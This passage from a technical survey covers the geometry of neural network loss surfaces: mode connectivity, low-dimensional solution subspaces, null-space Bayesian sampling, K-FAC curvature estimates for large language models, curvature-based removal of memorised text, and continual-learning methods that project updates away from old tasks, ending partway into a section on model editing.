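The network trained on random labels had to memorise them for 50,000 images, which took about 3.8 dimensions per image. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues could show only that a network with 1.2 million weights needed more than 500,000 dimensions.

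They also trained 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths on MNIST. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every extra weight added a dimension to the set of solutions, which fits the earlier finding by Sagun and colleagues that extra weights add only near-zero eigenvalues.

The 90 percent threshold is lenient. A linear classifier already gets about 88 percent of MNIST digits right, and the CIFAR-10 figures correspond to an accuracy of only about 50 percent. Li and colleagues also tried requiring full accuracy, but the resulting dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as the number of weights. The method also doesn't show whether one can move between solutions without the loss rising.

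### Curves between separately trained networks

If two networks start from different random weights, the straight line between their trained weights usually crosses a region of high loss. In 2018 two groups independently found curved paths between trained networks that avoid such regions. The existence of these paths is called *mode connectivity*, where a mode is a solution found by training.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method that chemists and physicists use to find the easiest route between two states of a molecule. They place a chain of intermediate weight vectors between two trained networks and hold the ends fixed. Each intermediate point then moves downhill, but only perpendicular to the chain, which keeps it from sliding along the chain to the nearest minimum. After each step they space the points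 evenly again and add new ones wherever the loss between neighbours is much higher than expected. The highest loss on the final chain is an upper limit on the barrier between the two networks.

They connected ten networks of each architecture. For the best CIFAR-10 classifier, a DenseNet, the training loss averaged 0.0005 at the ends of the paths and 0.0026 at their highest points, and test error rose from 4.9 to 5.1 percent. Barriers were generally lower in wider and deeper networks. They were more noticeable on CIFAR-100, where the loss for a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.04 to 0.30, still far below the 4.6 of an untrained network. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) also reports lower barriers in large networks than in small ones, using a different, probabilistic method.

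Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the curve itself. With the two trained networks at w₁ and w₂, they define

w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

which runs from w₁ at t = 0 to w₂ at t = 1 and bends towards θ in between. They then choose θ to minimise the average of L(w(t)) over all t between 0 and 1. At each step, they draw t at random, compute the gradient of the loss at w(t) on a batch, multiply it by 2t(1 − t) and use the result to update θ. The endpoints never move. A path of two straight segments that meet at θ also works.

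The table gives the worst point on each path. The training loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights.

| Network and dataset | Loss, endpoints | Loss, straight line | Loss, curve | Test error, endpoints | Test error, straight line | Test error, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.57 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
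| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.94 | 0.141 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

Low training loss did not always mean low test error. On the two-segment path for the Wide ResNet, the training loss never exceeded 0.037, but the test error reached 10.4 percent at one point, more than twice the error at the endpoints.

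The networks along a curve also compute different functions. On CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a point on the curve. Once that point was at least 40 percent of the way along, the average was as accurate as the average of the two endpoints. High accuracy along a path would be weak evidence that the loss stays low. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, one can shrink the weights almost to zero without changing any predicted class, then pass through zero and scale up to the weights of a second network. Accuracy along this path never falls below that of the worse endpoint, except exactly at zero, but the training loss rises substantially.

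Draxler and colleagues attribute the missing barriers to spare capacity. Suppose two solutions are identical except that hidden units A and B have swapped roles, and a third unit, C, has an outgoing weight of zero. C's incoming weights can change to match B's, and B's outgoing weight can then move to C. B no longer affects the output, so its incoming weights can change to match A's, and A's outgoing weight can move to B. A then replaces C in the same way. The function stays the same throughout, and while a unit has no outgoing weight, all its incoming weights are exactly flat directions. Separately trained networks differ by more than a swap, so this example illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it. Draxler and colleagues also conclude that the Hessian must have small eigenvalues that rescaling does not explain, because their paths join networks that are not rescaled copies of each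 other.

### Lines and simplexes

Both 2018 methods need two trained networks before the search for a path begins. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, train a whole line of networks in a single run. They start with two random endpoints, ω₁ and ω₂. For each batch, they draw α between 0 and 1 and minimise

loss at (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂ + β cos²(ω₁, ω₂).

A single gradient at the sampled point updates both endpoints, scaled by 1 − α for ω₁ and by α for ω₂. The cosine term is smallest when the endpoints are perpendicular, as the weights of separately trained networks nearly are. Wortsman and colleagues did not reward distance directly, because rescaling the weights of a network with batch normalisation often leaves its outputs unchanged.

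For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the endpoints of the line ended about 127 apart with the cosine term (β = 1) and 40 apart without it (β = 0), compared with about 173 for separately trained networks. Averaging the predictions of two networks on the line gave lower accuracy without the cosine term. With it, the averaged predictions of two networks from near opposite ends approached, matched or exceeded the accuracy of an ensemble of two separately trained networks, which takes twice as much training.

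The same procedure works for a *simplex*, which generalises a triangle to any number of corners. The network at the centre of a line or simplex was usually more accurate than one from ordinary training. But on ImageNet, the ResNet-50 line was slightly worse than ordinary training after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and better only when both ran for longer. Networks on the same low-loss line with similar accuracy on ordinary images could also differ in accuracy on corrupted ones.

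Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, build simplexes outward from trained networks. They add one corner at a time, starting it at the average of the existing corners, and train only the new corner to minimise

average loss at five random points in the simplex − λ log(volume of the simplex).

The volume term stops the new corner from collapsing onto the others. Its weight can be tiny (the base value is 10⁻⁸) because the loss is almost constant across the region, so even a slight reward for volume spreads the corners out.

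To measure how many dimensions such a region has, they joined two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 through more and more shared corners. Every network they sampled had a training accuracy above 98 percent. The volume had peaked at about 10⁵ but fell to about 10⁻⁴ at the eleventh shared corner, so they concluded that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. This lower limit depends on their search procedure and is far smaller than the number of flat directions that Hessian spectra suggest.

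The simplexes also improved ensembles. Three separately trained VGG-16 networks had a combined test error of about 6.2 percent on CIFAR-10. Extending each one to a triangle lowered the error to about 5.7 percent. Each new corner took 10 epochs of training, compared with 200 for a new network, but predictions take more computation because the method averages at least 25 sampled networks instead of three. For an image transformer, the simplex had a volume of only about 10⁻²¹, and the ensemble was barely better than the original network. Benton and colleagues attributed the small volume to unstable training.

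Both groups found their low-loss regions by training, without using the Hessian, so their results cannot show which Hessian eigenvectors at a given minimum lead into those regions.

### Sampling along the path of training

Bayesian methods average the predictions of many networks, giving more weight to those that the data make more probable. The resulting distribution over weights, the *posterior*, is hard to sample in millions of dimensions. Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, therefore sample in only a few:

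1. Train a network, then continue with SGD at a high constant learning rate and save the weights after each epoch.
2. Average the saved weights to get a centre, ŵ.
3. Subtract ŵ from each of the last 20 saved copies and find the first K principal components of the differences, the perpendicular directions along which the copies vary most.
4. Allow only weights of the form ŵ + Vz, where the K columns of V are these directions. Sample z from its posterior and average the predictions.

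With tens of thousands of examples and only a few free parameters, the posterior concentrates around a single point, so averaging over it adds nothing. Izmailov and colleagues counteract this by raising the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is a tuned temperature greater than 1.

A five-dimensional subspace was enough for notable gains on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet of 36 million weights. Finding the principal components took four minutes on a laptop, while training the network took about eight hours of GPU time. The choice of directions mattered in a small regression problem, where a subspace of ten random directions gave predictions that varied too little away from the data, and a plane containing a low-loss curve gave much more varied ones.

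The method takes its directions from the training path and doesn't use Hessian eigenvectors. Izmailov and colleagues, citing work by Gur-Ari and colleagues, expect the principal components to capture many of the sharp directions. This fits the valley model of Song and colleagues, in which batch noise keeps pushing the weights up the steep walls. A useful low-dimensional subspace can therefore consist largely of sharp directions, in which a short step changes the predictions a lot.

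### Sampling from the null space

*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) takes the opposite approach and uses zero curvature directly. It starts from the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights with covariance (G + αI)⁻¹. As in MacKay's calculation of effective dimension, G is a sum over examples and the variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is 1/(λ + α). This variance is small in sharp directions but never zero, so sampled networks make somewhat different predictions on the training data than the trained network does. Practical versions often keep only the diagonal of G, which makes the predictions differ more.

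The two-weight network at (1, 1) is an example. G has eigenvalue 2 along the sharp direction and 0 along the flat one, and α is 0.01:

| Covariance | Variance, sharp direction | Variance, flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full G | 0.50 | 100 |
| Diagonal of G only | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Null space of G only | 0 | 100 |

The diagonal version cannot tell the two directions apart. Miani and colleagues sample only from the null space, the span of the eigenvectors of G with eigenvalue zero. They never compute the eigenvectors. With squared error, it is enough to require that a step leave every training output unchanged to first order, and they impose these conditions a batch at a time:

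1. Draw a random vector ε with one normally distributed entry of variance 1/α per weight.
2. For batch b, let M_b be the batch's stacked Jacobians, with one row per output per example.
3. Remove the part of ε that would change the batch's outputs: ε ← ε − M_bᵀ(M_bM_bᵀ)⁻¹M_bε.
4. Do the same for every other batch, then go through all the batches again several times, because correcting for one batch can undo part of the correction for another.
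5. Add the final ε to the trained weights.

For a batch of ten images and ten classes, step 3 requires inverting only a 100-by-100 matrix. Each pass through the batches takes about as much computation as an epoch of training. The number of passes needed depends on the angles between the batches' conditions. For two conditions at 60 degrees, each pass divides the remaining error by four, but at 10 degrees it removes only 3 percent.

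Miani and colleagues prove that every sampled network makes the same predictions on the training data as the original, but their proof covers only a linearised network, whose outputs change in proportion to the step. Without the linearisation, a step of length 1 along the flat direction of the two-weight network halves its output. Samples can also land far from the original weights, typically at a distance of √(k/α), where k is the number of flat directions. With a million flat directions and α = 100, that distance is 100.

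In experiments, null-space sampling left accuracy unchanged, as expected from the theory. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 stayed at 89.4 percent, while the diagonal Laplace approximation lowered it to 87.2 percent. The samples also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. For a network trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), the samples disagreed more on a random handwritten digit than on a random clothing image 86 percent of the time. The original network was less confident on the digit 71 percent of the time. For a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs of house numbers, the same measure improved only from 87.4 to 88.1 percent.

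The computation grows quickly with the number of outputs. ImageNet also gives about a billion conditions, far more than the 28 million weights of the transformer that Miani and colleagues tested, so the null space could contain only zero. They therefore require only that each example's loss stay constant to first order, which gives one condition per image. Steps that meet this weaker requirement preserve the network's loss but can change its outputs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 72.6 to 71.6 percent, although the network's confidence matched its accuracy better. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.4 to 85.5 percent, and the average negative log-probability of the correct class rose from 0.42 to 2.64.

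## Curvature of language models and what their flat weights store

Miani and colleagues had to weaken their conditions for a transformer with 28 million weights. Many language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights, so nobody can compute their flat directions exactly. Researchers instead approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix G one layer at a time, or estimate the Hessian's spectrum from a few Hessian-vector products. They have also removed the flattest parts of a model's weights to see which abilities get worse.

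### K-FAC and influence functions

The usual approximation is K-FAC, which Papyan tested on image classifiers. The name is short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, and James Martens and Roger Grosse proposed the method in 2015 to speed up training. If h is the input to a layer and e is the backpropagated error for a label drawn from the model's own predictions, the layer's block of G is the average over examples of hhᵀ ⊗ eeᵀ. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC replaces this average with a product of two averages:

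G_layer ≈ M_in ⊗ M_out,

where M_in is the average of hhᵀ and M_out is the average of eeᵀ. It also sets all the entries of G that link different layers to zero.

A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its block of G has about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries, while M_in and M_out together have only 272 million. If v is an eigenvector of M_in with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of M_out with eigenvalue λ, then uvᵀ is an eigenvector of the approximation with eigenvalue λμ. Eigendecomposing these two much smaller matrices is therefore enough to rank 64 million directions from sharp to flat.

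K-FAC averages over inputs and errors separately, so it loses any connection between them. Suppose a layer has one weight. Half the examples have input h = 1 and error e = 0, and the other half have h = 0 and e = 1. The gradient eh is always zero, so the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC gives ½ × ½ = ¼. A variant called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue λμ with the average squared gradient along that eigenvector.

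Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work of this kind had 300 million. An influence function estimates how the weights would change if training had included one more copy of some text. If g_new is the gradient on that text, the estimated change is

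−(1/N)(G + αI)⁻¹ g_new.

The classical formula uses the inverse of the Hessian and assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, but language models are not trained to that point. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced the Hessian with G and added a constant to its diagonal, as Hassibi and Stork had done. EK-FAC was about as accurate as an iterative method that can need thousands of Hessian-vector products, and it was far faster. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

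Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much error each simplification adds, using small tanh networks that classify 8-by-8 images of digits. For a network of depth 8, replacing the Hessian with G accounted for 3 percent of the total error, and ignoring links between layers accounted for 13 percent, compared with 7 percent at depth 1. Using K-FAC's eigenvectors added 27 percent, and using its eigenvalues as well added the remaining 58 percent. They discarded every eigenvalue with magnitude below 0.0001 before inverting, so these figures are weak evidence of how well K-FAC describes the flattest directions.

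### Spectra of models with tens of billions of weights

Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, spread Hessian-vector products over eight GPUs and ran the Lanczos method on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ten steps on Wikipedia text gave ten nodes, and the one at 0.0145 had almost all the spectral weight. The other nine lay between −82,222 and 21,408, and their combined weight was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to some 50 of the 70 billion directions. On news text, the heavy node was at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

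Ten steps cannot show how flat those other directions are. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. For m = 10 that is 1 percent, or about 800 for this model, so a direction with curvature 100 would be counted in the node near zero. Rounding can also add an error of up to about 0.015 per step, by Granziol's bound, when the largest eigenvalue is 82,000, so neither position of the heavy node is distinguishable from zero. Granziol leaves open whether the Hessian has low rank or just has very many nearly flat directions.

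Granziol and Khurshid Juarev then studied OpenAI's open 120-billion-weight model in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They estimated Hessian-vector products from differences between gradients, the method Pearlmutter had improved on, because it works while the weights stay split across many GPUs. In tests on a 160-million-weight model, outlier eigenvalues were visible with step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001, but not with 0.00001 or 0.01. Granziol and Juarev used 0.0001 for the large model.

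The very large negative eigenvalues they found come from the residual term, which grows with the errors in the model's predictions. Text unlike the training data should therefore make them larger. HessFormer reports some evidence for this in Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. The negative eigenvalues of a 12-billion-weight Pythia model disappeared as Granziol averaged over more of the model's own training text. On Wikipedia passages, they shrank but stayed large.

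Nobody outside OpenAI knows the 120-billion-weight model's training data, so outside researchers cannot make the same comparison. The passages were 64 tokens long, which gives the model little context to predict from and probably increases its errors. Granziol and Juarev ran only ten Lanczos steps and lacked the resources to vary the amount of text to see how much sampling noise had widened the spectrum. They call the plot "only indicative". They also suggest, but did not test, that the negative eigenvalues may be related to hallucination.

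Meterez and colleagues used a much smaller model and far more Lanczos steps, running 1,200 steps on a 150-million-weight language model with 10 million tokens from the same source as its training data. Storing the Lanczos vectors for one copy of the model took about 750 gigabytes. The Hessian still had negative eigenvalues, although its largest eigenvalues agreed with those of G. In models trained on batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the spectrum changed shape after about the 8,192 largest eigenvalues, which is the size of the vocabulary. This resembles the rule for image classifiers, with tokens as classes. The eigenvectors for these largest eigenvalues lay mostly in the output layer. The smaller eigenvalues followed a power law, and their eigenvectors spread over the layers roughly in proportion to each layer's size.

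### What carries over away from a minimum

Since a language model is not at a minimum, the loss may still slope along a direction whose eigenvalue is near zero. Meterez and colleagues estimated how much moving along each direction could reduce the loss. For a quadratic loss, the reduction is (gᵀv)²/(2λ), where g is the gradient, v is the eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. After rescaling the weights to match Adam's step sizes, they found that this reduction fell very slowly down the ranking of G's eigenvectors. Moving along a direction ten times further down could still reduce the loss by 63 to 79 percent as much. Because each tenfold step down the ranking also contains ten times as many directions, most of the possible improvement in the part of the spectrum they could resolve lies in its flatter end.

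The connection between G and the model's predictions holds at any weights, so it also applies to language models. A small step along a flat direction of G barely changes the predictions on the text used to compute G, whether or not training has finished. This is a good reason to prefer G to the Hessian when editing a language model.

### Does each layer have its own curvature?

K-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation on Qwen-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. They multiplied the model's Hessian by a random direction and took one transformer layer's part of the result, then repeated the calculation with the direction set to zero outside that layer. If no curvature linked the layers, the two results would be equal. Averaged over 28 layers, the relative error was 0.94 and the cosine between the two results was 0.31.

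These numbers are bad, but a random direction is a severe test because every other layer contributes to the result. If the contributions are roughly perpendicular, a cosine of 0.31 means that a layer's own weights supply about 10 percent of the squared length, while the other 27 layers supply an average of a little over 3 percent each.

The results were worse for a 1.3-billion-weight DeepSeek model after fine-tuning on code, with a relative error of 1.21 and a cosine of 0.004. Rounding may partly explain this, since the fine-tuning used mixed precision. The differences between the two results averaged 0.004, which is less than the typical error of about 0.01 that the paper gives for its method in 16-bit arithmetic.

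The theory that seems to contradict this result concerns smaller blocks, each containing the weights of a single class or a single hidden unit. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* that having many output classes pushes the Hessian towards a block-diagonal form with these blocks. For a linear softmax classifier that gives each of C classes probability 1/C, the curvature within a class is proportional to (1/C)(1 − 1/C), and the curvature linking two classes to −1/C². The ratio of the second to the first, ignoring sign, is 1/(C − 1), which is 1/9 for ten classes and about 1/32,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer, the ratio shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√C.

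Dong and colleagues proved this only for random initial weights and for curvature within a layer. Both results can be true, since different units in one layer can be nearly independent while different layers remain strongly coupled.

Testing the full Hessian also makes K-FAC look worse than it is, because K-FAC approximates only G. Hong and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network, as in the two-weight network, the residual term is zero within each layer's weights and appears only between layers. The separation is less clean in a transformer, whose layers each contain several weight matrices, but some of the coupling in Qwen may come from the residual term, which K-FAC does not approximate.

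The importance of coupling between layers depends on how the matrix is used. An influence function inverts the whole matrix, so leaving out the entries that link layers can distort the result everywhere. If a step d changes only one layer, those entries contribute nothing to dᵀGd. For edits confined to a few layers, K-FAC's errors within each layer are probably the larger problem.

### Removing the low-curvature part of a model's weights

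Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to find out what low-curvature weights contribute. Merullo and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Their main subject was OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights and public training data. Their edit of a weight matrix W has three steps:

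1. Compute M_in and M_out from about 20 million tokens of text, and find their eigenvectors vⱼ and uᵢ.
2. Write W as a sum of components cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. Rank the components by their curvature λᵢμⱼ, keep the sharpest until they account for 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the others to zero.

They applied the edit to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They gave the model the openings of passages that it had continued word for word before the edit, and counted how often it still did so. One alternative deletes the small singular values of W without using curvature. Another, BalancedSubnet, uses labelled examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off.

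| Measure | Original | K-FAC edit | Singular values | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

The quotations were not used to choose any of the edits, so they test whether an edit removes memorised text in general. The K-FAC edit does not preserve the loss, since it raised the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) from 2.95 to 3.13. This is unsurprising, because the discarded components hold 40 percent of the estimated curvature in those matrices. Unlike the saliency of Le Cun and colleagues, the ranking also ignores the size of each component, so the edit can delete large components with low curvature.

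Deleting small singular values worked about as well on this model, so the table alone does not show that curvature is the key to recitation. Results on two other models are stronger evidence. A version of OLMo-2 with about a billion weights still recited 27.7 percent of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6 percent after the singular-value edit. The other model was an image transformer that had memorised random labels for a tenth of its training images. Both edits cut the share of these images given the memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, but the K-FAC edit recovered the true label for 66.5 percent of them, against 58.9 percent for the singular-value edit. The K-FAC edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

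### Effects on arithmetic, facts and reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited OLMo-2 7B on ordinary tasks. The ranges below cover several benchmarks of each kind.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
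| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same chain of reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent on the mathematics questions but went from 26.1 to 26.3 percent on the computer science questions. Among factual relations, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It dropped by 78 percent on who runs which company but hardly changed on the largest city in each country.

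These results have at least two explanations, which Merullo and colleagues could not tell apart. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other kinds of text use. The researchers do not claim to have erased the memorised text, since it may reappear after further training. They needed examples of recited passages to choose which layers to edit, although the edit itself uses no labels.

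### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example curves sharply. This is compatible with the edit because G is an average over examples. If we compute G from a million passages, a direction with curvature 1 on every passage has an average curvature of 1, while a direction with curvature 100 on one memorised passage and zero on the rest has an average of 0.0001.

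| | Shared direction | Memorised passage's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on the memorised passage | 1 | 100 |
| Average curvature | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Rise in that passage's loss after a step of 0.3 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| Rise in the average loss after a step of 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.0000045 |

A rise of 4.5 in the passage's loss makes the passage about 90 times less likely but barely changes the average loss. The direction that stores the passage has an average curvature 10,000 times lower than that of the shared direction. Averaging over many other examples dilutes the contributions of such individual directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel" in the average, but contributions to G are never negative, so they cannot cancel.

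A direction with a near-zero eigenvalue in the Hessian of the average loss may therefore still matter a great deal for a few examples, or for a skill that few examples need. An eigenvalue of exactly zero in G is more informative, because it requires zero curvature on every example in the average. Confident predictions also flatten G, so if a model recites a passage with near certainty, G can look fairly flat even when computed on that passage alone.

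### Tests with exact curvature

K-FAC's errors could have affected these results, so Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed each layer's G exactly in small networks. They trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorise. They projected one layer's weights onto the k sharpest eigenvectors of its G. In the first layer, keeping about 45 eigenvectors gave nearly full accuracy on real images but only about 30 percent on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as k increased, so the projection could not separate them.

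To test the dilution argument, they measured what fraction of the examples contributes to each eigenvector's curvature, by computing the participation ratio over examples instead of eigenvalues and dividing by the number of examples. In the first layer, this fraction fell roughly tenfold from the sharpest eigenvectors to the flattest. Real images contributed most of the curvature at the sharp end, and noise images contributed mainly at the flat end, as the argument predicts.

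The argument worked less well for real images with wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues changed 10 percent of the training labels, the mislabelled images contributed in a constant proportion across the spectrum. Dilution alone does not explain why projection still affected these images differently from correctly labelled ones, or why the network recovered some of their true labels.

They also trained small transformers on a limited set of linear rules, which the models had to infer from examples in the input. The transformers first learned to handle new rules, then lost some of that ability as they memorised the training set. Keeping only the sharpest directions of the feed-forward weights in the second of three blocks recovered about half the lost ability. Doing the same to that block's attention weights, which combine information across tokens, made performance worse.

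The choice of data for computing G also mattered. In one of the later layers of the mislabelled network, the sharpest directions favoured the correct labels when Bernstein and colleagues computed G from only the correctly labelled images. The separation weakened when they included the mislabelled images, and it broke down across all layers together. An edit that relies on flat directions can therefore protect or destroy the same ability, depending on which examples are used to compute G.

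## Learning and editing inside the flat subspace

Training a network on a new task usually damages what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Directions that are flat for the old loss offer a way around it, provided the new loss slopes along them. With w₀ for the current weights and d for the change, the aim is to

minimise L_new(w₀ + d) while L_old rises by at most ε.

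Near a minimum of the old loss, the condition is roughly ½dᵀGd ≤ ε. Methods differ in what they use to estimate G and in whether they discourage or forbid movement along sharp directions.

### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published elastic weight consolidation, which discourages such movement, in 2017. If training on the old task ended at weights w*, training on the new one minimises

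L_new(w) + (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where Fᵢ is the ith diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix on the old data and c sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffest on the weights that affect the old predictions most. After computing the F values, one no longer needs the old data.

A diagonal penalty doesn't capture flat directions that combine several weights. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), both F values are 1, so a step of 0.1 in any direction adds 0.005c to the penalty. The loss on the old task rises by 0.0107 along the sharp direction but only 0.0000125 along the flat one.

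A penalty compromises between the old and new tasks even when the curvature is exact. Suppose that along one eigenvector of the old task's Hessian, with eigenvalue λ, the new loss is ½(x − 1)², where x is the displacement from the old weights. If the penalty coefficient c is 1, training settles at x = 1/(1 + λ). A hard projection with a cutoff of 0.1 instead keeps x at 0 when λ is above the cutoff and lets it reach 1 when λ is below.

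| Old curvature λ | Penalty: distance moved | Penalty: rise in old loss | Projection: distance moved | Projection: rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |

The penalty does the most damage at intermediate curvature, where the two tasks have about equal influence. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) add in *CurvDelta* that the penalty's weight does not translate into a chosen tolerance ε, so one learns how far the old behaviour has drifted only after training.

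### Projecting out the old gradients

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues forbid the harmful directions outright. They store the gradient of each network output on each old example, and allow only steps perpendicular to all of them. If g is the gradient of the new loss and S is a set of perpendicular vectors spanning the stored gradients, the new step follows

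g̃ = g − Σ (gᵀv/‖v‖²) v, summed over the vectors v in S.

To first order, a step d changes an old output by the output's gradient times d, which is zero for every allowed step. The stored gradients are the rows of the Jacobians Jₙ, so these steps satisfy Jₙd = 0 and lie in the null space of G. Miani and colleagues later imposed the same conditions on random vectors.

The vectors in S have to be perpendicular. If two stored gradients both equal (1, 0) and g is (1, 1), subtracting the overlap with each gives (−1, 1), which still changes the old output. To prevent this, *ORFit* (2022) removes each new gradient's overlap with the existing vectors before storing it. *ONG* (2025) notes that the projected step still lowers the new loss, because the slope along −g̃ is −‖g̃‖². If the new gradient lies entirely in the span of the old ones, g̃ is zero and there is no step to take.

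The average gradient of the old loss is zero at a minimum, so requiring updates to be perpendicular to it rules nothing out, although storing only that average would take far less memory. *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the goal of keeping each old example's loss unchanged. The Gauss-Newton matrix for that goal averages each example's gradient times its transpose, so the individual gradients matter even when their average is zero.

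The main obstacle is storing the output gradients. A task with 50,000 images and ten classes has 500,000 of them, each as long as the weight vector. For a model with 7 billion weights, even 1,000 gradients take up 28 terabytes. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls this storage prohibitive for deep learning. Farajtabar and colleagues suggest keeping one gradient per example, for instance the gradient of the average raw score. The average is a weak choice for a softmax classifier, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, which can change while the average stays the same.

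The stored gradients also describe the network as it was at the end of the old task. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the method resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its outputs are nearly linear in its weights and the gradients hardly change. They found that in ordinary networks the gradients change enough to matter.

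### Projecting out the old activations

In 2021 two methods avoided storing gradients by using the inputs to each layer. They were Adam-NSCL, by Shipeng Wang and colleagues, and gradient projection memory, by Gobinda Saha and colleagues. A layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, so a change ΔW alters the layer's output by ΔWh. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the layer's inputs on the old data. The basic projection replaces the layer's gradient E with

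E(I − QQᵀ).

Any old input can be written as h = Qz for some z. Because QᵀQ = I, (I − QQᵀ)Qz = Qz − Qz = 0, so the step leaves the layer's output on h unchanged. If every layer is updated this way, the first layer's outputs on old inputs stay the same, so the second layer's inputs do too, and so on up to the network's output. The argument uses no Taylor expansion, so it holds for steps of any length, whereas orthogonal gradient descent preserves old outputs only to first order.

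The projection limits what the layer can learn. On a new example, the layer's gradient is ehᵀ, where e is the backpropagated error, and the projection keeps only the part of h orthogonal to the span of the old inputs. Suppose a layer has three inputs and the old data span only the first two dimensions. The layer can still learn from a new input (1, 0, 1) through its third entry. But a new input (1, 1, 0) lies in the old span, so its projected gradient is zero and the layer learns nothing from it.

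With enough old examples, the inputs of a real layer vary at least slightly in every direction, and no exact null space remains. Both methods therefore use a threshold to protect only the directions in which the old inputs vary most. This allows some forgetting, which grows with the length of the step. For a layer with 4,000 inputs, Q has at most 16 million entries however many examples there are.

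### AlphaEdit

Model editing applies these ideas to single facts, such as the name of a company's new head. Methods such as MEMIT treat a feed-forward weight matrix W as a lookup table. The layer's input at the last token of the subject's name is a key k, and the output Wk is a value that encodes what the model knows about the subject. To make a key k₁ return a new value v₁, the simplest change to W is

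Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁).

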